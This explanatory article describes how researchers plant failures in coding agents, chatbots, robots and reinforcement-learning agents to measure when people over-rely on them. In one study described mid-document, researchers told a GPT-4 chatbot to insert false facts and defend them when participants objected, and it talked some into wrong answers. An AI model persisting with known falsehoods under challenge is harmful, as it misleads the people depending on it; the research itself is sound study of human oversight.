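# Planted failures in a test agent: making an agent succeed and fail on purpose to study when people rely on it

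## Reliance, and why studying it needs an agent that fails

A *planted failure* is a mistake in an AI agent's work that an experimenter caused, chose or wrote, so the experimenter knows in advance where it is and what is wrong. A *natural failure* is one that a system produces by itself in ordinary use. Researchers plant failures to study when people rely on an agent. They arrange for a *test agent*, which may be an AI system, a robot or a simulation, to succeed on some tasks and fail on others, and they record what the people working with it accept. The practice goes back to simulated process plants in the 1980s. Researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models, which are trained on text and can write code, operate a web browser or argue a point.

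In *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python six small programming tasks each and a coding agent to do them with. Participants read a brief and asked for a function, which the agent wrote straight into the file. They could then read the code, run it on examples, ask the agent questions or run a prepared set of checks, and they handed the work over once the checks passed and it seemed good enough. The agent's code was correct on two of the six tasks. On two more, it passed every check but broke one of the less obvious requirements or went wrong on an unusual input. These were *silent failures*, which no error message or failed check reveals. The remaining two were *visible failures*, in which the checks failed and a comment named the problem. The introductory instructions had warned participants that the checks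 covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures with a usable outcome. They let the other 43 through, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers could count these misses because they knew beforehand which functions were broken, and where.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

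The participants' use of the code is *reliance*, which is observable behaviour such as accepting an agent's output or leaving the agent in control. *Trust* is a person's attitude towards the agent, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The distinction comes from work on industrial and aviation automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that a person may also have to rely on a system they trust little. A questionnaire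 about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people accepted.

*Over-reliance* means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. *Appropriate reliance* means both accepting right output and rejecting wrong output.

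| | Agent is right | Agent is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Person rejects** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table is a simplification that researchers have refined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) splits the outcomes by the answer a person gave before seeing the advice, since someone who already agreed with the agent may not have relied on it. The formulas for scoring reliance build on that split. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) compares the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone, which adds a case where the two are about equally good and the choice hardly matters.

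Reliance is harder to measure with language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a model's answer may be right in one part and wrong in another, and that a user may keep one sentence and drop the next. The user's decision is then hard to classify as "accept" or "reject". A planted failure partly solves this problem because the researcher can check whether one particular defect survived into the final work. Dissanayake and colleagues did this by scoring each silent failure as resolved or unresolved.

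To rely on the agent when it is right and not when it is wrong, a person has to know something about where it fails. The *error boundary* separates the inputs the agent handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, write it as a function *f*, which takes an input *x* and the agent's output *h(x)* and returns true if that output is correct. A person's *mental model*, their idea of what the agent does and when it errs, is a second function *m*. It takes *x′*, the features of the input that the person can see, and returns true if the person expects the agent to be right. The person over-relies on the agent where *m* is true and *f* is false, and under-relies on it where *m* is false and *f* is true.

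Suppose a tool that advises doctors on which patients are likely to return to hospital always errs on young patients with low blood pressure and never on anyone else. A doctor who has noticed only that it errs on the young will reject good advice about young patients with normal blood pressure. The doctor may also judge when the tool errs using information the tool lacks, such as whether a patient skips medication.

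In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, an agent called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing if they declined the judgement and pressed a button for the correct answer. If Marvin is right with probability *p* on a given type of object, accepting its judgement makes money on average only when 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.8.

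Suppose that Marvin is right on 80 of 100 objects. Someone who always accepts Marvin's judgement breaks even, and so does someone who never accepts it. A participant who knows the error boundary accepts the 80 correct judgements, declines the other 20 and earns $3.20. Marvin's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the gain comes entirely from the participant's mental model.

### Why the agent must both succeed and fail

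Suppose one participant in the programming study checks every function against the brief and accepts only correct code, while another accepts whatever the agent writes. If the agent never fails, both accept all six functions. They differ only in how they respond to incorrect code, and they never saw any, so their records are identical and no statistical analysis can tell them apart. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about highly accurate systems, where a user who follows every suggestion will do well but is merely complying.

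Researchers need failures even if they can watch participants check the agent's work. A careful participant presumably takes longer and opens the brief more often, but this is only a sign of judgement, and researchers have to find out how good a sign it is. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent failures they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, a comparison that requires both caught and missed failures. They also found participants who would have counted as diligent with a faultless agent, because they checked its work, but who missed the failure. Some ran generic tests that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it.

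If the agent always fails instead, every rejection is correct, so a participant who rejects everything on principle looks like an excellent judge. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) come close to this case in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Their participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a language-model adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that always argued for it persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the one that never did.

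The lower figure may not reflect discernment, because when there are only two options, participants can answer correctly by picking the one that an always-wrong adviser argues against. Jones and colleagues foresaw this, and reasoned that people who had learned such a cue might examine the adviser's claims less. To get around this problem, they had the adviser argue in the fifth conversation for a true answer with some participants and a false one with others, whatever its record. True claims had an advantage only among people who were already very confident in their own answer. Participants seem to have been judging the adviser's record more than its arguments.

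People also don't reliably learn to reject an agent that is always wrong. In the experiments without feedback, the unhelpful adviser persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive.

Mixing successes and failures lets researchers distinguish good judgment from blanket acceptance or rejection, provided they score decisions about right and wrong output separately. In the programming study, where four of the six functions were wrong at first, a perfect judge would have made six correct first decisions, someone who accepted everything two, and someone who rejected everything four. A single total would therefore overstate the judgment of someone who rejected everything. Ibrahim and colleagues note that past research has often measured reliance on right output and reliance on wrong output separately.

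### The cost of waiting for natural failures

Waiting for a real agent to fail would be simpler than planting failures, but if failures are rare, most participants may never encounter one. Suppose an agent has a *failure rate*, the share of tasks on which it fails, of 2%, and each participant does 20 tasks. The probability that a participant encounters no failures is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67%. About 27% of participants will encounter exactly one, and only about 6% will encounter two or more.

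In a study with 36 participants, about 24 people will see no failures and so contribute nothing to the measurement of over-reliance. Only about two will see more than one failure, which is necessary to compare a person's responses across failures. The study will yield about 14 failures in total (36 × 20 × 0.02 = 14.4). If participants accept half of these, and the failures are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 26 percentage points, so the true rate of over-reliance could be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

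The 14 will also vary in how visible and how serious they are, and chance will decide which tasks and people they affect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. They stress that an accuracy score does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. An agent may also succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so two participants who make the same request may not encounter the same failure.

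Choosing error-prone tasks produces more failures but does not make them equally common across tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) began with a study of twelve people using a web-browsing agent on three tasks that sometimes caused errors. Among completed attempts, the person and agent together got one of nine wrong on the first task, five of ten on the second and ten of twelve on the third. The researchers had to check the results by hand and adjust the standard of correctness where a participant had changed the plan. When failures occur naturally, researchers must find each error before they can tell who missed it, and they can miss a silent failure as easily as participants can.

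Dissanayake and colleagues planted failures in their agent, scheduling 144 across 216 tasks, half of them silent and half visible. At a natural failure rate of 2%, they would have needed 7,200 tasks to get as many failures, or 1,200 people doing six each, and they could not have controlled the kind of failure. But their agent failed in two of every three tasks, and that rate may itself change how people behave.

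### Three uses

The simplest use of planted failures is to measure reliance. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), the researchers put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers on three kinds of task. Participants also had a search engine. The study defined over-reliance as the extent to which the misinformation reached or influenced the final submission. Because they had planted the errors, the researchers could trace them from the chatbot's answers into the participants' work.

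A researcher may instead want to teach people when to rely on an agent. The failures must then follow a pattern that people can learn, and participants must find out about them. In Bansal and colleagues' game, participants received feedback after every decision, so they could learn from each wrong acceptance. Researchers who want to measure reliance often need to withhold feedback because it changes the behaviour under study, as Jones and colleagues' results with and without it show. To study how people treat an agent whose mistakes go uncorrected, a researcher must not reveal the mistakes until the end.

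Planted failures can also test whether an explanation or interface helps. Researchers compare how many errors people catch with the old display and with the new one. After their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, if the researchers had recorded only speed and confidence, the interface would have looked like a clear success. They needed cases where the agent was wrong to see that it was not.

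### From simulated dairies to explainable AI

The method took shape in research on process control. In experiments published in 1996, Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulation to repeat their work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat, cooler milk recirculates, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator can set the pump by hand or leave it on automatic.

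The faults were in the pump and in its display. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, 10% more, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. The display showed the true rate, a rate 10% too high, or one with random error. Combining the three pump behaviors with the three display behaviors gives nine plants, one without faults and eight with faults whose size and location the experimenter had set. A change in an operator's trust could therefore be compared with a known fault. In Lee's first replication, operators rated their trust at about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with one that had random error.

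Muir and Moray reported that faith in the machine best predicted people's trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. This is one of the method's best-known results, but it has held up less well than the method itself. Lee found that dependability was generally the best predictor throughout.

These experiments dealt largely with trust as an attitude. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation supervised by Moray, tied trust more closely to reliance. In four experiments on a similar plant, with faults that came and went or persisted, a fault affected trust over several trials. Trust alone did not explain when operators used the automatic controllers. A model that combined trust with operators' confidence in their own manual control, and with each person's general leaning toward or against using the controllers,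 accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. An operator who distrusts the automation may still leave it on because there is no better option.

Machine learning brought the question back in a new form, because its models were opaque even to the people who built them. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), written for prospective contractors, listed what a user of such a system should be able to say, including "I know when you succeed", "I know when you fail" and "I know when to trust you". In Bansal and colleagues' terms, the user should have a correct mental model of the error boundary. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) set out the evaluation plan. People would do a task with full explanations, partial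 ones or none, or with an ordinary system for comparison, and researchers would measure their mental models, their performance and whether their trust was appropriate.

By July 2021 the programme's user studies had included about 12,700 participants. One lesson Turek drew from them in *Explainable AI (XAI)* was that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Researchers could learn this only by studying systems that were sometimes wrong.

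Most of this work studied systems that give a single recommendation. Language models can give persuasive answers whether or not they are correct. For these models, Ibrahim and colleagues identify controlled studies with planted errors as the source of data for plotting how often people rely on a system against how often it is right. They also expect measurement to become more necessary as models improve, because the remaining errors become rarer and more convincing. A study with a given number of participants will then contain fewer natural failures, and researchers will find them harder to spot.

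## Scripting, selecting and inserting failures

Researchers can plant failures without changing a model's learned parameters, the numbers that training sets and that determine what the model does. They can write the agent's behaviour themselves or have a hidden person produce it. They can also pick real outputs so that a set number are wrong, put an error into a correct output, or replace a trained agent's action at a moment of their choosing. The preparation is much the same each time:

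1. The researchers assemble tasks whose correct answers they know, or can establish by a fixed standard such as an expert's ranking.
2. For each failure, they write or choose a wrong output and record exactly what is wrong with it.
3. They try the failures out on people who will not take part in the main study. A failure that everyone catches, or that no one does, reveals nothing about how participants differ.
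4. They check the outputs that should be right as strictly as the wrong ones. If one of these contains an unnoticed error, a participant who rejects it for good reason will look under-reliant.
5. They rotate the failures, so that a task on which the agent fails for some participants is one on which it succeeds for others.

Rotation matters because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent advises on 12 tasks and is wrong on four. If the four are the same for everyone and happen to be hard, participants will do badly on them even if they ignore the agent. Researchers can instead run three versions of the study, with 20 participants in each, in which the agent errs on tasks 1–4, 5–8 or 9–12. On each task, 20 people then get wrong advice and 40 get right advice, so the researchers can compare the two groups' answers. This takes 24 outputs, a right and a wrong one for every task, instead of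 the 12 a fixed design needs.

### Scripts and hidden operators

A script sets the agent's behaviour before the study begins, so the study doesn't need a working agent. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, analysed two experiments in which participants searched a series of places with a simulated robot. The robot entered each place first and advised them whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but anyone who entered a dangerous place without it died in the simulation. The researchers scripted the robot's sensor readings, which determined the order of its right and wrong recommendations. In the first experiment, one version of the robot was always right. Another, which had a faulty camera, reported places with an armed person inside as safe and was right 80% of the time.

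Everyone with a given version of the robot got the same advice, so differences in outcome among them came from their own decisions. Participants who had made more correct choices later rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity, even after the researchers controlled for its version and how often participants had followed its advice. If the robot's errors had varied from person to person, the higher ratings might have reflected better advice.

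An experimenter can also plant an error in the information an agent uses, rather than scripting its recommendation directly. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2015), in *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, describe a similar simulation in which the robot estimates the likelihood of a threat from its sensor readings, such as a 67% chance of toxic chemicals, and then decides what to advise. The experimenter lowers the robot's ability by feeding it false readings or by letting it overestimate the accuracy of its sensors. The rest of the robot's behaviour is consistent with the initial error, so a robot with a faulty camera can truthfully explain that it detected no gunmen.

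Scripts work well when participants have few choices, such as gear or no gear, but a participant who can ask the agent anything will soon ask something the script does not cover. In a *Wizard of Oz* study, a hidden person produces the behaviour that participants attribute to the agent. This operator can answer an unexpected question and still make the planned mistake at the planned moment. The method also lets researchers study agents that nobody has built yet.

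But each session occupies a trained operator, so large online samples are impractical. The operator may also reply too slowly to pass for a machine, make unplanned mistakes, or treat participants differently depending on the result the operator expects. Researchers can limit these problems by giving the operator prepared replies and a rule for choosing among them, but this reduces the flexibility that is the reason for using an operator.

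### Wrong suggestions for radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with scripted suggestions from a purported AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide what to do next. The interface looked like a working AI system. Images in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), show it loading a mammogram, evaluating it and displaying a heatmap that the radiologist could turn off.

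The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The 11 inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the 11 with moderate experience, accuracy fell from 81.3% with correct suggestions to 24.8% with wrong ones. It fell less for the five most experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

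These gaps compare readings made with wrong advice to readings made with right advice, and the right advice presumably raised accuracy. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out that the researchers did not compare readings with the system to readings without AI. Because the study had neither that baseline nor a rotation of the wrong suggestions across mammograms, part of the gap could also come from the 12 cases being harder.

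*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* shows the size of this problem. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI findings, and on some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers suspected an abnormality in 11 of 30 readings of these scans without the AI and in 23 of 30 with it. Without the unaided readings, researchers might have attributed all 23 to the AI. The most experienced readers suspected an abnormality in 11 of 30 readings both times.

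A reader may also reject the AI's wrong suggestion and pick a different wrong category, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean the reader followed the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation, therefore counted a trainee as following the AI only if the trainee's answer matched the AI's incorrect suggestion.

None of this makes it likely that the radiologists ignored the suggestions. A fall of 60 points is too large to attribute to case difficulty without good evidence. But the exact figures are weak evidence of what would happen outside the experiment. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

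### Selecting real outputs

A researcher who wants real mistakes can collect an agent's outputs, sort them into right and wrong, and show participants a chosen mix. The researcher controls how many failures participants see, but can only choose from the kinds the agent produces. When failures are rare, finding them takes the most effort, and any silent failure the researcher misses is grouped with the correct outputs.

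For *Plan-Then-Execute*, a study with 248 participants, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) got three flawed plans and three correct ones by selecting tasks. Their agent, built on the language model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday request and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers picked ten tasks from an existing set of agent tasks and had a small pilot group rate how risky it seemed to rely on the assistant for each. They kept three high-risk and three low-risk tasks, with a balance of simple and complex requests and of correct and flawed plans. They present the plans as the model's own output and don't mention planting errors in them.

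The flaws are ones a researcher might not think to write. One plan put two currency exchanges under a single main step, and the agent skipped the second because it performed only one action per main step. The plan for a credit card payment lacked a step to look up the full card number. The plan for a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's actions, and the agent submitted the repair request twice.

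Selection also left all three flawed plans in high-risk tasks and all three correct plans in low-risk ones, so a difference in how people treated them could come from the plans, the stakes or the subject matter. Each task had only one starting plan, so the study could not show the same task with a correct plan to some participants and a flawed plan to others. Because a language model can produce different plans for the same request, researchers could run each request many times and keep one correct plan and one flawed one.

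The labels "flawed" and "correct" describe the plans, and they poorly predicted what the agent then did. The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit a plan nor step in while the agent carried it out. The trust figures are derived from the share of participants whose trust matched the quality of the plan, as scored by He and colleagues.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
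|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust barely changed while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, which supports the researchers' conclusion that plausible plans misled people. But the scoring has a problem, because the researchers asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, then scored their answers against the quality of the plan. They therefore counted people as mistaken for doubting the Japan plan, although the agent chose the wrong itinerary in nearly every run, and for trusting the credit card plan, although that task usually came out right.

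He and colleagues reported the Japan failure openly and scored trust in the execution separately, but their study shows that researchers have to check the good cases all the way through to the agent's final result. If the agent runs afresh for each participant, they have to check many runs. The alternative is to record one run and show it to everyone.

### Editing a correct output

Editing starts from a correct output and changes something in it, as when a researcher seeds a defect in working code. The right and wrong versions then differ only at the planted error, so they are well suited to rotation, and the researcher decides how serious and how conspicuous the error is. The hard part is making the rest of the output consistent with the change. If a researcher raises a hotel's nightly price but leaves the total as it was, an attentive participant may notice that the sum is wrong without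 checking the price.

A chatbot is harder to edit because it writes its answers during the study and participants can question them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, the researchers instructed the model to make errors, so it did much of the work of a Wizard of Oz operator. For the two tasks with separate factual errors, they prepared the errors in advance and told the model to stand by them or justify them when participants asked about them. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities, used a chatbot built on GPT-4 and had 15 minutes for each exercise.

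One task was to summarise a 700-word article on sneezing. The researchers had a model alter facts from the article and picked 11 alterations that a reader could detect only by reasoning from context. One changed what sneezing flushes out from particulates to cells. Another task was to plan a trip to Copenhagen. The model wrote accurate recommendations and then falsified them, and the researchers kept 20 errors that a web search could expose, such as wrong admission prices.

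In the remaining task, participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon and, separately, in a desert, with the chatbot's help for only one of the two rankings. The researchers wrote a false ranking for each setting and told the model to defend it. For the moon, experts rank matches last, but the chatbot ranked them third.

The researchers used a pilot with 54 people to design these rankings. Where the pilot group had come close to the experts' answer, the researchers aimed to leave the item in place, because an obvious error could have led participants to stop using the chatbot. They moved other items further from their correct positions. Someone who copied the false moon ranking would have placed each item an average of 5.1 positions from the experts' choice, about as far as if they had shuffled the 15 items at random (5.0).

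The pilot also showed that people did worse on the desert exercise than on the moon exercise. After the researchers dropped three items from the scoring of each, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08). The exercises may still differ in difficulty, but the researchers also varied which one came with the chatbot, so any remaining difference should largely cancel out.

Participants ranked the items significantly worse with the chatbot than without it in both settings. Each person had also worked alone, so the researchers could subtract that score from the one with the chatbot. Dratsch and colleagues had no such baseline. Mouse and keyboard logs gave some idea of how the errors ended up in participants' answers. In the trip task, participants with high over-reliance typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance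 did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted.

The instruction to stand by the errors was a large part of the planted failure. Some participants challenged the chatbot, and one asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another reported, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." A model that admitted its errors when challenged would have confirmed these participants' doubts, so the study measured reliance on a chatbot that never backs down. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that even advanced models often stick to a wrong answer. They had also told participants to use the chatbot and to take the experiment seriously, or risk lower pay, which may have raised reliance further.

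With a live chatbot, it is also uncertain which errors each participant saw. The trip score was the number of planted errors in the finished itinerary divided by 20, the total number planted. Someone who asked about only two museums might have seen only a few errors, and would have scored as careful even if they believed everything the chatbot said. Dividing by the number of errors that appeared on each participant's screen would remove this problem.

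### Overriding a trained agent

When an agent acts in a long sequence of steps, a researcher can let it run and override its action at chosen moments. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Decisions that Explain Themselves* with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Overriding an action does not change the agent's *policy*, the rule it has learned for choosing an action in each situation.

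The agents either drove cars in a simulated town or commanded units in the video game StarCraft II. In each task, the researchers overrode the agents' decisions at ten time steps. Seven developers of such agents then looked for abnormal behaviour using two systems that explained the agents' decisions in words. One was LangXRL, which Wu and colleagues had built, and the other was an older method used for comparison.

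In the driving task, each of the seven developers had ten overrides to find, 70 in total. With LangXRL they reported 94 decisions, including 61 of the overrides (87.1%). With the older method they found 66.2%. Each developer used both systems, so anyone who saw the same ten overrides twice would have found them more easily the second time. Using a different set of overrides with each system, and rotating the sets, would prevent this.

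The other 33 reports were about steps that the researchers had not overridden. Wu and colleagues had other practitioners judge these steps, and they classed 27 as abnormal too, so the agent had evidently also failed on its own. If the researchers had counted only reports of overrides as correct, they would have recorded 33 false alarms instead of six. However, the practitioners judged only decisions that a developer had reported, so the number of natural failures that everyone missed is unknown.

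Some of the 27 may have been after-effects of the overrides. When a researcher forces a car to swerve, it ends up in a position that the agent might never have reached by itself and may not have learned to handle. Researchers can check by replaying the episode without the override to see whether the later mistake disappears.

Overrides may also be easier to notice than natural failures, especially in a study of explanations. LangXRL finds the reasons for a decision by hiding objects from the agent's view and measuring how much the policy's choice changes. Those reasons may not fit an overridden action, because the researcher chose it instead of the policy. One developer described using this mismatch as a sign that something had gone wrong, such as when the system highlighted a unit's low health but the unit attacked anyway. When an agent errs by itself, its action and the reasons both come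 from the policy and may agree. Part of LangXRL's advantage could therefore come from exposing overrides, which would be of little use to a developer whose agent simply has a bad policy.

Wu and colleagues also found that changing the decisions reported with LangXRL raised the driving agents' success rate from 20.6% to 62.3%. About two thirds of those decisions were overrides the researchers had inserted, so much of the gain presumably came from undoing them.

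The developers knew they were looking for faults, so the experiment measured how well people find failures when that is their job, not how much they rely on the agent in ordinary use. Seven end users also rated how well they knew when the agent would work, but they saw no overrides. Researchers have to change an agent's training or weights if they want its mistakes to come from its own policy and recur whenever the same situation does.

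## Building failures into a trained agent

Researchers can give an agent a flawed policy by damaging the trained network, rewarding the wrong things, or restricting what the agent encounters while it learns. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

### Damaging the network

Programmers can judge a set of software tests by making small changes to a program, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and counting how many of the altered programs the tests catch. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to neural networks in *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?* and called the method *Mutant Agent Generation*. They wanted agents of known quality so that they could measure how well people tell a better agent from a worse one.

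Their agents played a version of noughts and crosses on a board of nine squares by four, where four in a row wins. For each square, the network estimated the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. The agent subtracted the chance of losing from the chance of winning and usually moved to the square with the highest result. The researchers trained a base agent for 125,000 games against a player that moved at random. They then made each mutant in four steps:

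1. Copy the base agent's network.
2. Choose one of its layers.
3. Add a random number to the weights in that layer, drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
4. Save the result as a new agent.

Each weight *w* in the layer becomes *w* + ε, where ε varies from weight to weight and σ sets its typical size. The researchers used σ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 on each of six layers, which gave 24 mutants. With a little noise, the agent plays almost like the original, and with a lot, it plays roughly at random. The researchers kept five mutants of widely spaced strength. The mutants were very easy to make because they needed no further training.

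To establish the true ranking, the researchers had each pair of agents play 1,000 games, or 5,000 games per agent.

| Agent | Noise (σ) | Layer | Tournament wins (of 5,000) | Win rate against a random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base) | None | – | 4,470 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 3,811 | 94.2% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 2,712 | 92.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2,017 | 73.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1,474 | 81.4% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 503 | 48.0% |

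The ranking depends partly on the test. Agent 5 beat the random player more often than agent 4 did, but it won fewer tournament games and lost 592 of its 1,000 games against agent 4. Agents 3 and 4 were close to equal, with agent 3 winning 526 of their 1,000 games against each other. Two equally good players would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in ten.

Ten participants then had two hours to watch the agents play each other and rank all six, with charts showing how an agent had scored each square. Two participants got the whole ranking right. Across all ten rankings, 29 of the 60 placements were exactly right, compared with an expected 10 from guessing. The total number of places by which a participant's six placements were off averaged 3.8. A random order would average 11.7, and a completely reversed one would score 18.

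Seven people correctly placed the best agent, and seven correctly placed the worst. Only three correctly placed agent 3, and three correctly placed agent 4. Those two were so evenly matched that some of the mistakes may have been fair readings of the games people happened to see.

Four participants watched many games quickly and placed an average of 4.25 agents correctly. Five watched fewer games more carefully and averaged 2. One of the two people with a perfect ranking saw 34 games, and the weaker agent won about a quarter of them, including one in which the worst agent beat the best. Ten people are too few to show which approach works better, but the result makes sense if an agent's quality shows mainly in how often it wins, because watching more games gives a better estimate of that and studying only a few closely can mislead.

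### General and specific weakness

A participant who ranks the agents perfectly knows which one to choose. That doesn't tell them when to overrule it.

Suppose two driving agents each fail on 20 of 100 trips. The first fails on a fifth of trips of every kind, so its owner would have to drive all 100 trips to avoid every failure. The second fails on all 20 night trips and no others, so its owner would have to drive only those 20. Only the second agent has a specific weakness that its owner can use as a rule for when to rely on it.

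Noise in the weights tends to weaken an agent's play in general, because every decision passes through the damaged layer. A mutant's errors still depend on the position on the board, so they may have a pattern, but nobody chose it and it may not match anything a person can see. In the dissertation that includes the ranking study, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*, Dodge (2022) contrasts noise with blindness to a particular square, which causes systematic errors. Dodge and colleagues also doubt that mutants imitate the systematic errors typical of machine learning.

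Another way to make an agent weak overall is to stop training early. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) made a weak agent by training it for a tenth of the usual time. Dodge saved copies of a network at ten points during a short training session and played each against six simple players, most of them rule-based. The earliest copy won 47 of 600 games and the last won 72, but the number of wins rose and fell in between, peaking at 79.

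The ranking study contained a weakness with a recognisable pattern, though the researchers had not planted it. To train the base agent, they estimated the value of each move by playing ten games from that position with both sides moving at random. A random opponent often misses a winning square, so these estimates understated threats. Dodge reports that the resulting agent defended poorly, and the mutants were copies of it. One participant noticed that agent 3 kept misjudging obvious defensive moves. Knowing this could help someone relying on the agent, but a score based on the ranking gives participants no credit for noticing it.

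### Changing the reward

Changing the reward to discourage a particular action can give an agent a more specific weakness. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2020) describes three agents built for the video game Frogger, whose settings and test results show this effect. The player moves frogs one at a time across a busy road and then a river, jumping from log to log, to reach lilypads on the far side. The player has three lives and loses one if a car hits the frog, the frog falls into the water, or the player uses up 100 moves without finishing the level.

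The researchers tuned the "optimized" agent to play well. They let the "high-vision" agent see cars from further away, and they gave the "fear-water" agent a far heavier penalty for dying in the river. After training, they tested each agent over 2,000 games.

| | Optimized | High-vision | Fear-water |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Settings** | | | |
| Range for seeing cars, horizontal / vertical (pixels) | 60 / 40 | 140 / 120 | 60 / 40 |
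| Reward for dying in the river | −200 | −200 | −10,000 |
| Initial value of every action | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| **Test results** | | | |
| Average level reached | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Lives lost in the river | 2,395 | 411 | 0 |
| Lives lost to cars | 1,051 | 888 | 3,604 |
| Lives lost by running out of moves | 14 | 3,027 | 2,396 |

The initial value is the agent's starting estimate of how much reward an action will eventually bring. A high initial value makes untried actions attractive, so the agent explores more.

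The researchers changed the fear-water agent's penalty for dying in the river to twice the 5,000 points it could earn by reaching a lilypad. The agent never reached a lilypad and never died in the river. It could cross the road, but at the grass strip before the river, its policy gave going forward a lower value than any other move. It was usually killed by a car on the road, and otherwise it ran out of moves.

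The high-vision agent lost fewer lives to cars than the optimized agent, but it unexpectedly ran out of moves 3,027 times, compared with 14 for the optimized agent. It could detect a car in a given direction but not how far away it was, so its longer range probably made it treat distant cars like near ones and wait when it could have crossed.

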